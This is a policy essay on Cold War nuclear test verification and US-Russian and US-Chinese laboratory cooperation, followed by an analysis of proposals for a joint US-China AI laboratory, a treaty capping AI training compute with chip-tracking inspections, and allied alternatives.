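CORRTEX works only if the country testing a bomb announces the test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it could not help to enforce a ban on all tests. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the longer the two governments spent on CORRTEX, the longer they would put off a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the whole dispute over verification served to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural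 Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted such a ban, but Gaffney's testimony is hard to dismiss because he opposed one.

### Private seismologists in Kazakhstan

The first American monitoring stations near the Soviet test site were private. The US government had tried earlier, proposing in 1979 to put an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it decided that it could not supply the seismometers, even though they were for verifying arms control.

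In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a senior Soviet physicist, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that his government would let a foreign group place seismometers around the test site in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) was already campaigning for such a project. Cochran and a co-author call Velikhov's message "an astonishing reversal of Soviet government secrecy". On 28 May 1986 NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to ending nuclear tests.

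*Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021) recounts that the group quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. In early July, seismologists from the University of California installed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Later that month they took their first recordings to a scientific conference in Moscow. The recordings showed earthquakes but no explosions, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same.

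That pause made it easier for the Soviet government to be open, because it had no tests to hide and the American seismologists were helping to publicise its offer. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a new agreement moved the three stations elsewhere. The project still disproved the common assumption that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments on its territory.

Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the project with helping to break the deadlock in the official talks. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that a government agency continue the work with 12 stations, but the White House refused, even as it complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet test sites. American universities reached their own agreement with the Soviet Academy the next year, and by 1993 they had made good progress toward a network of about 20 stations.

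### Two explosions in 1988

In 1987 the American and Soviet governments brought specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. They decided to test the rival methods on real explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never had a chance to work together before. The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement for the experiment in May 1988.

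Each side would explode one of its own bombs and let the other measure the yield at the test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to the Nevada Test Site for the first explosion on 17 August. Their presence caused tension among the workers there, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with American scientists present.

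The American government's own cables at the Nevada test reportedly measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. This was awkward because the government had for years treated high readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating. American officials said the test was legal, and readings slightly above 150 were within the margin of error they had claimed for CORRTEX. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed that the United States had not broken the treaty, saying that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, as planned.

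Seismic methods also produced a plausible yield for the Soviet explosion. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used two kinds of seismic waves and calibration curves from earlier work to estimate it at 113 kilotons.

The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990 that provided for both methods and for data exchanges. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it took effect on 11 December. The last Soviet nuclear test was seven weeks earlier, so American inspectors never used the treaty's new powers on a Soviet explosion.

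The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification. That is probably right, but the experiment seems to have solved a political problem more than a technical one. Seismologists could have made their estimates much more accurate with a few announced Soviet yields, which the original treaty would have provided on ratification. Senators who doubted such estimates could more easily accept a treaty once American scientists had measured an explosion at the Soviet test site themselves. The British physicists who took their laser to Moscow in 1969 had convinced Western colleagues in much the same way.

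The experiment also largely avoided the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal more than they should. A cable ten metres away measures the strength of an explosion but reveals little about how the bomb works. An accurate reading still required some information about the bomb's container and the bomb's position inside it, and a more precise method might have required the two sides to reveal more.

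Joint technical work and arms control helped each other in this case. Weapons scientists from the two sides met because of the treaty, and their work gave the Senate a reason to approve it. But their joint work produced a method for measuring bombs, and neither side could use that method against the other.

### Securing Russian plutonium

Viktor Mikhailov led the Soviet team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. He thought the experiment's main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Hecker (2017) agrees that this unintended result mattered most. The laboratories needed those contacts three years later, when the Soviet Union broke up.

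In early 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Russia had inherited enormous stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet system had protected these stocks with fences, guards and secret police, but had not kept reliable accounts of the amounts. This was dangerous once salaries stopped arriving. During 1992 an employee at an institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, taking a little at a time and staying within the losses the institute's accounts allowed for.

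The laboratories began with basic science, including experiments that used explosives to produce very powerful electrical pulses. From 1994 they also worked together to protect nuclear material. They installed radiation detectors at gates, put seals on containers, measured what was inside and recorded the results on computers. The basic research was closer to weapons work than these safeguards were, though it did not involve warhead designs.

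In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), a discussion among participants, Hecker says people were surprised to hear of joint work on something so sensitive. He attributes much of the work's success to personal friendships, which he traces partly to the 1988 experiment. The laboratories could then take on the complex warhead safety work that Ding describes, under a December 1994 agreement.

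The participants' accounts are strong evidence that the 1988 experiment made the later work easier, but weaker evidence that the later work depended on it. Russia badly needed money and the United States feared that plutonium would be stolen, so the two governments had good reasons to cooperate even if their scientists had never met. Despite the scientists' friendships, Russia never let American teams into the two plants that went on assembling its warheads.

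The work declined as Russia recovered and grew less willing to receive aid. A 1992 agreement that covered much of the American assistance expired in 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department suspended many contacts with Russian nuclear institutes. In December 2014 Russian officials told the Americans they would no longer accept help at most Russian nuclear sites. In October 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on joint nuclear research.

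Cooperation on the International Space Station continued through the same crises because neither partner could easily run the station alone. By 2014 Russia could afford to guard its own plutonium, so it gave up little by leaving the nuclear work. Equipment and trained people remained in Russia afterwards, but the United States lost most of its chances to check whether Russia was maintaining them.

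### The first contacts with China

China's weapons scientists looked for American contacts before their Soviet counterparts did. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in July 1978 and arranged most of the visits that followed. Few people knew of his ties to the Chinese weapons programme. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, Agnew told the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang that he was interested in "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

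In 1982 Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in the western desert, according to Hecker. He went as a private citizen and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. The dispute over Kazakhstan had shown that the rock affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. Another American group went to Lop Nur in 1990. Three of its five members were associated with intelligence work on foreign countries, and their hosts knew it. When Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return in 1994, the Energy Department refused.

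Civilian work went more smoothly. The United States began helping China regulate the safety of its nuclear power industry in 1981, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. From 1984, the Energy Department's laboratories trained Chinese specialists in measuring and tracking nuclear material. By July 1994, five of them had finished long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to build China's own system.

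Hecker wanted to do in China what his laboratory was doing in Russia. In October 1994 he took four colleagues to Mianyang in south-western China, the main site of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. His hosts seemed candid and said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. While the Americans were there, the academy tested a bomb at Lop Nur. Despite the friendly visit, Hecker learned only much later that its purpose, according to the researcher Hui Zhang, was to prove the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads.

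The exchange programme that followed was smaller than Hecker had hoped. The State Department limited it to safeguards and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. The two sides held five large workshops in two years. In June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. But the Los Alamos scientists lost their close contact with the Chinese weapons designers, because those designers did not work on most of the approved topics.

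The American government had reason to treat China differently. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither had much to learn from the other about making bombs. China had conducted about 45, so it would have gained far more than it gave in any exchange about weapons. This fits Grieco's argument about relative gains, although American officials mostly spoke of espionage and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

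### The espionage charges

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead for submarine missiles. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Its report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

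That March, The New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. The government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and prosecutors later had him held in solitary confinement. They never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker nevertheless thinks Lee's security breaches were very serious.

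A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence for the CIA in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel noted that contacts between laboratories could be valuable for safety and asked for a separate assessment of them.

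No public evidence shows that secrets leaked through the exchange programme itself, but it ended anyway. American officials and members of Congress strongly discouraged contacts, and China broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

The attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume. But the general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons laboratories' parent agency, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial".

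The Chinese insisted because the Cox report had humiliated them. Hu told Hecker that many people in China, even the scientists' relatives, believed the country's weapons pioneers had stolen their results. The two groups of physicists shared a technical language but could not work together because their governments disagreed about how to describe the past. Drexler expected this kind of trouble in arms talks and thought joint technical work would largely avoid it.

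### What China learned and what remains

Hecker, who spent years building the exchanges with China, regards them as a good policy that American politicians wrecked. His involvement makes that view unsurprising, but his case has some strong points. Civilian cooperation continued after 1999. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the security of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre in Beijing that trains people from across the region in nuclear security.

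His account also shows how hard it is to share only safety knowledge. He thinks China was less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans run a laboratory. Visiting scientists saw how university research, experiments and computer models fit together, and many Chinese students learned the same habits at American universities. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself along those lines. It now has about 23,000 employees and its own graduate school to pass on tacit knowledge.

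Guards and classification rules cannot stop this kind of technology transfer, because it involves no secrets. Christopher Kraft of NASA had doubted that Soviet organisations could copy American management, but the Chinese academy apparently did something similar. Still, the 1990s programme was so small and closely supervised that it can have contributed little compared with the universities. Hecker also argues that China would have built a strong laboratory anyway, and that its warheads cannot advance much beyond the designs it tested before 1996.

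China's weapons laboratories have also worked with Russia's since about 1992, mostly on science related to weapons. In 2020 the head of the Chinese academy sent the Russian laboratories medical supplies and a letter about their long friendship. China's weapons scientists were therefore not isolated when the American programme ended, but the United States lost one of its few views into their work.

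Hecker now describes technical cooperation on nuclear matters between the American and Chinese governments as "essentially nonexistent". A recent congressional report accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, and he thinks it sounds alarmingly like the Cox report. Some unofficial contact continues. Experts from both countries have met several times since 2018 in a dialogue on nuclear security that NTI organises with two Chinese partners.

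## Proposals for a joint AI project

By 2025, almost no technical contact remained between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. That April, two academics, Goldstein and Salib (2025), proposed a joint AI laboratory in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They suggested merging a leading AI company from each country and giving the new laboratory enough money and computing power to stay ahead of everyone else. In November, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

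The two proposals apply joint development and arms control to the same technology and the same rivals. Neither is close to adoption.

### The OpenSeek proposal

Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" and argue that limits are less suited to AI than to nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but giving up the most capable AI also means giving up its civilian uses, which they expect to matter even more than the military ones.

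Sharing, on the other hand, is much easier with AI, because a model is computer code and a country that gives its rival a copy still has its own. If the leader always shared its best model, the other side would catch up at once and nobody could win the race. But either country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib propose the joint laboratory to solve this problem. As long as the laboratory is the best in the world, each government knows that it has access to the best AI.

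One proposal is to merge OpenAI and China's DeepSeek into a laboratory called "OpenSeek". The American and Chinese governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. Each country would also get roughly half of the chips used to run the finished models, because a country with 10,000 times as many chips could run 10,000 times as many copies.

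Both governments would join to avoid the dangers of a race. The loser could face an opponent with unassailable military power, and a rival that saw itself falling behind might attack the leader while it still could. A joint laboratory would give both countries the technology at the same time and reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

This argument is more persuasive to the country that is behind. The United States would give up a lead, and President Trump still wants to win. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he told reporters in July 2026, as quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). China may not care enough about winning to give up much for it. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most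 mental work. In Chan's view, they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to boost many industries. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, though they think it may start if Americans keep insisting that there is a race.

Goldstein and Salib do not say who would own the merged company, how the two governments would settle disagreements, or where the computers would be located. ITER's partners took years to agree on a site for their fusion reactor, which has little military value.

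### A secret rival

The joint laboratory would have the best researchers and the most chips, which is supposed to make a secret rival project pointless. That might discourage an outsider, but a partner could start a secret project at home from the joint model, and a single improvement it kept to itself would put it ahead.

Each country would also have the equipment for a secret project to build a better model. It would hold about half of the shared chip supply, and many of the chips that run models can also train them. It could set its copies of the joint model to work on designing the new one. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, so a secret project might not need many human researchers whose absence others would notice.

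Making sure that no country was developing AI outside the joint laboratory would require the same inspections of each country's chips as a treaty limiting AI, so the laboratory would not avoid the hardest part of enforcing limits.

The need to stay ahead also conflicts with safety. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than companies in a race. But if it stopped for a year to study a dangerous model, a partner with a copy could overtake it. So could a company, since Goldstein and Salib do not propose to ban competitors. The laboratory could stop without fear of losing its lead only if both governments were sure that everyone else had stopped too.

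### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone needs to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers learn how to make a superintelligent system share human values, which could take decades. People could go on using today's AI. The paper lists a joint global project among the alternatives to its plan, and rejects them because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to solve that problem.

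The treaty would limit the number of calculations that go into training a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | Allowed |

The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and trained with about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

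The limits are enforceable, Scher and colleagues argue, because the most advanced training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Verification would have four parts:

1. Governments find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. Owners move the chips into monitored buildings. Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, anywhere else. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
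3. Inspectors track new chips from the few factories that make them.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need constant physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the work.

The permitted cluster is so small because a hidden cluster of that size could train small models quickly but not large ones. If each H100 does about 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper limit.

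The limits would apply to training for any purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish military models from medical ones, which is one difficulty of inspecting a dual-use technology. The 1946 plan for an atomic authority took the same approach to uranium mines.

Drexler's objection that a ban has no natural stopping point still applies. A training limit of 10^24 operations is exact, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Because algorithms keep improving, the treaty would also have to restrict research, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce those restrictions. This enforcement is the weakest part of the plan, because an idea for a better algorithm requires no space or electricity until someone tests it.

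A council would govern the agreement, starting with only the United States and China, and other countries would join under a mix of rewards and pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years. They accept that the agreement has large drawbacks but think racing would be worse. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian power.

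### A joint project as the way out of a ban

A treaty limiting AI training needs a way to end, and a joint project could provide one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares conditions under which governments might relax a limit on training. One of them, which Scher and colleagues also list, is the creation of a global AI project. The project could develop AI at a pace its members chose while the limits still applied to everyone else.

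The combination addresses a weakness in each proposal. The treaty's inspectors would look for secret rival projects, so the joint project could slow down without being overtaken. The joint project would offer governments some of the benefits they give up under a ban.

Finke rates a global project high on verifiability, since everyone could see whether it existed, but low on precedent and protection of national sovereignty. The project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to any single member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out. A global project would also reduce the danger only indirectly, because it would still have to decide when further development was safe.

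Finke's own recommendation is more cautious. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. The notice period would give the other members time to respond if an outsider started building.

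The most detailed recent plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also combines restraint with sharing. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, and in it the United States and China regulate AI together. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), they would track 98.5% of AI chips to audited sites. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that anyone would need about ten years to secretly assemble enough computing power. AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s, then pause at the level of a human genius while researchers worked on controlling it, with superintelligence arriving in 2040.

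Under Plan A, AI would still transform the economy despite the limits on it, which answers Goldstein and Salib's complaint that limits sacrifice the benefits of AI. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s under the plan.

The harder problem is dividing the gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection would not settle this, because the two sides would disagree about the terms even if both complied with them.

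Sheehan (2026) avoids that bargain by asking for less. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* proposes "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan describes as modest and pragmatic. As the name suggests, the two countries would work side by side without a shared institution.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, presents a formal counterpart to Friedman's dilemma. It examines when the leader in a race can persuade a rival to stay out by sharing some of the leader's knowledge. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without the bomb promised not to build one and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

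The model has a leader and a laggard, and the gap between them is the number of discoveries that only the leader has made. In each period, each player decides whether to do research. The rules are:

- Research costs 1 per period. It produces a discovery with probability *ν* and an accident with probability *φ*. Every accident costs both players *λ*, whoever caused it.
- Each discovery earns *α* per period from then on. If both players have it, they get half each.
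- Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has a probability *θ* of being the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives *τ* in every later period, and the loser pays *κ*.
- *δ* is how much the next period counts compared with this one.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is certain to win and keeps the breakthrough. The laggard receives tested technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on.

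The payoffs in this illustrative example are calculated here from Stafford and Trager's rules, using inputs from one of their figures. Let *δ* = 0.95, *ν* = 0.4, *θ* = 0.1, *α* = 0.9, *τ* = 1 and *κ* = 4, and let accidents caused by each researcher reduce each player's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period (*λφ*). An income of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 0.95/0.05, or 19.

If the laggard accepts the deal, it can expect the following in each period:

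- a gain of 0.36 × 0.45 × 19 = 3.08 from the technology it receives, since the leader has a 36% chance of an ordinary discovery
- a loss of 0.25 from the leader's accidents
- a loss of 0.04 × 4 × 19 = 3.04 from the 4% chance that the leader makes the breakthrough

The total is about −0.21 per period. The deal has a 96% chance of lasting into the next period, so its whole value to the laggard is −0.21/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. The same method gives the other values in the table, after allowing for changes in the gap during a race. All the values leave out what each player earns from its existing knowledge. The leader's values are for the moment after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

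| Gap | Leader shares | Leader keeps its knowledge and races | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 24.9 | −2.4 | 1.7 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | −2.4 | −8.2 | The leader stops sharing |

The deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. When the gap is three, the leader is so far ahead that it no longer needs to offer its rival something to stop racing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

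Sharing can therefore slow a race or start one. If the leader gave away an extra discovery at a gap of 2, or a spy stole one, the laggard would be close enough to race. Export controls that widened the gap to 3 would also end the deal, because the leader would no longer have a reason to share. Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. If *κ* falls from 4 to 1, the leader has less to fear from losing and refuses to share at any gap.

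In other versions of the model, the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge. Such a deal can collapse where sharing would last, because the gap keeps growing and the laggard can foresee that the leader will eventually stop paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race.

OpenSeek would instead leave no gap between the two countries. If they got the breakthrough together, neither would have to accept losing. The danger is that the partnership could break up and leave the rivals level. With the numbers above, each could then expect 12.9 from a race and would not settle for the laggard's −2.4, so a bargain that requires one side to accept losing could not restrain them.

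The model leaves out war and sabotage, and it assumes that an accident does the same harm however advanced the technology is, so it cannot represent a disaster that ends the game for everyone. The size of the real gap is also hard to determine. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but a lead in months doesn't show how many discoveries separate them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), which has its own model of a leader and a follower, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. People often confuse these measures, but they can differ, partly because the follower learns from the leader's discoveries. The paper also considers an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research, a narrower kind of sharing than Stafford and Trager's.

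### Cheating and leaks

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would sign an agreement intending to break it. They expect that American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They consider inspection almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

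The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues regulates training, so inspectors would not need to examine a model's output. Dodge and Hochberg reply in effect that computing power cannot be capped or inspected either. But their own policy depends on knowing where the chips are, and they describe how smugglers and cloud services already get around American export controls. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will also have trouble keeping chips from China. A treaty would at least let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

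Stafford and Trager also reply that a deal can survive some cheating. A small secret programme may not worry the leader much, and a large one would need people and equipment that are hard to hide. In one version of their model, the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all. Even then, the laggard has little reason to cheat if the breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or severe, though the model is less reassuring when the breakthrough is close.

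Dodge and Hochberg's most serious objection to joint development is the risk of leaks. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager acknowledge research suggesting that countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They answer that one of the same studies found countries less likely to start a weapons programme once they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. The lesson may be that technical help is dangerous without inspections and a promise not to build weapons, which would again mean combining joint development with arms control.

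The comparison with civilian reactors is limited because partners in a joint AI laboratory would share the most advanced model itself, while a country with a civilian reactor would still have more work to do to build a bomb.

### An allied project instead

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, rejected Goldstein and Salib's idea before they published it, calling a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". Supporters of joint AI projects often cite the International Space Station, ITER and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Belfield answers that these are mainly scientific projects with little military use, whereas advanced AI is arguably a vital strategic asset and the risk of theft is very high.

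Belfield proposes that the United States develop AI with its allies and private companies, on the model of the F-35 fighter programme. Allied countries share the cost of the F-35 and get access according to what they contribute, though the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield compares such a project with a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities, and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility.

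Belfield expects an allied project to frighten China less than an American one, though it would not end the race between the two sides. A president could not easily plan a surprise attack that needed the consent of several allies. The project could also show China edited versions of its safety assessments, and rivals might later use it to monitor each other. Goldstein and Salib's warning still applies, because China might attack to keep a large allied lead from growing.

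Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed plan for an allied project, though it says many of the specifics are probably wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

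Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China could only join later. Later members could buy up to 23% of the shares. Even if China bought them all, the founders' 67% would be just enough to outvote it. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan under which it could have been outvoted in a similar way.

Forethought proposes a joint project among close allies, with safeguards in case the United States seizes it once it has succeeded. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take two-thirds of the founders. If close allies need these safeguards, the United States and China would need at least as much protection from each other.

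Forethought also worries about concentrating so much power. If there were only one legitimate developer, no competitor could expose its mistakes or replace it if a government abused it. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. A US-Chinese laboratory would spread control across two governments, but together they might dominate everyone else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that any club of advanced states risks deepening the divide between them and other countries, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear treaties.

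*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", a group of countries outside the two superpowers, build advanced AI together, with CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The United States and China would then have another competitor to include in any agreement.

### Shared language when know-how is the prize

AI researchers in the two countries use the same mathematics and much of the same software, so Drexler's claim about a shared technical language should apply to them particularly well. They have still needed help with terminology. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says its dialogue with American experts produced three reports on AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts the resulting glossary among several joint research efforts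 that grew while cooperation between the governments broke down.

A shared language would help OpenSeek's engineers work together. Goldstein and Salib welcome this, and compare it to Silicon Valley parties where researchers from rival companies exchange ideas. Companies regard such leaks as a fault, but Goldstein and Salib say that in a joint laboratory they would be "a feature". That makes sense if both governments want to stay level, but a government that wants to stay ahead would lose its lead faster the more easily the engineers understood each other. For Apollo-Soyuz, each country could build its half of the docking mechanism without learning how the other made its own, but two teams that train one model together cannot separate their work as easily.

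Shared mathematics also would not settle when AI was safe enough. Finke expects that governments might disagree with their own expert council because they weigh the dangers differently. One government might worry most about mass unemployment, and another about AI that escapes human control.

### What the companies would have to accept

A joint AI project needs agreement from more people than the joint projects discussed during the Cold War, because private companies own most of the leading AI laboratories, whereas governments owned the spacecraft, bombs and nuclear plants. For example, OpenAI's shareholders and staff would have to accept any merger with a Chinese competitor, and the staff could resign. Belfield thinks the American government is unlikely to take over the large AI companies, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to long legal battles.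 The companies would therefore have to expect a profit from any joint project. Under Forethought's proposal, one or more of them would work as contractors.

Security would be another obstacle. Belfield notes that secret government sites often admit only citizens and may exclude people with close relatives in a hostile country. Such rules would make it harder for a project among allies to recruit, and a laboratory with Chinese and American staff could not use them.

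A treaty requires less cooperation from the companies than a joint project does, since a government can forbid training whether or not they are enthusiastic. But it would take away their most valuable future product, and they are well placed to resist. Much of the lobbying for a race with China already comes from the technology industry, according to Rendall and colleagues. Drexler's claim that joint projects cause less domestic conflict is only partly right for OpenSeek, because its two companies would gain public money and chips while all their competitors would face a rival backed by two governments.

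Some of the companies are open to international control. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would coordinate safety, standards and oversight, so OpenAI would not have to share its models. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum that year that they would prefer slower development, but they doubted that governments could reach an international agreement.

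## What rival governments have agreed on AI

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have issued matching statements about nuclear weapons, renewed a science agreement that leaves out AI, and promised to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents. These commitments fall far short of a treaty on superintelligence or a joint laboratory. Arms control for AI has moved more slowly, in separate talks among a much larger group of countries in Geneva.

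### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In separate summaries of the meeting, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had not said this together before.

China and the United States agreed on the sentence about AI even though China had suspended their nuclear arms control talks that July. It did so to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan, another case of linkage.

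Both sides gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence, because neither is known to want a machine that decides on its own to start a nuclear war. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. The sentence also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and AI could produce the warning, summarise the intelligence and recommend the targets while a human still made the decision. Neither government defined "control" or offered a way to check it. Checking would mean inspecting the other side's nuclear command system, which neither government would probably allow.

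### A science agreement without AI

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, weeks after they established diplomatic relations, and renewed it roughly every five years. By 2023 many members of Congress thought it helped China's armed forces. The governments extended it twice, by six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024. In December they signed a five-year extension backdated to August.

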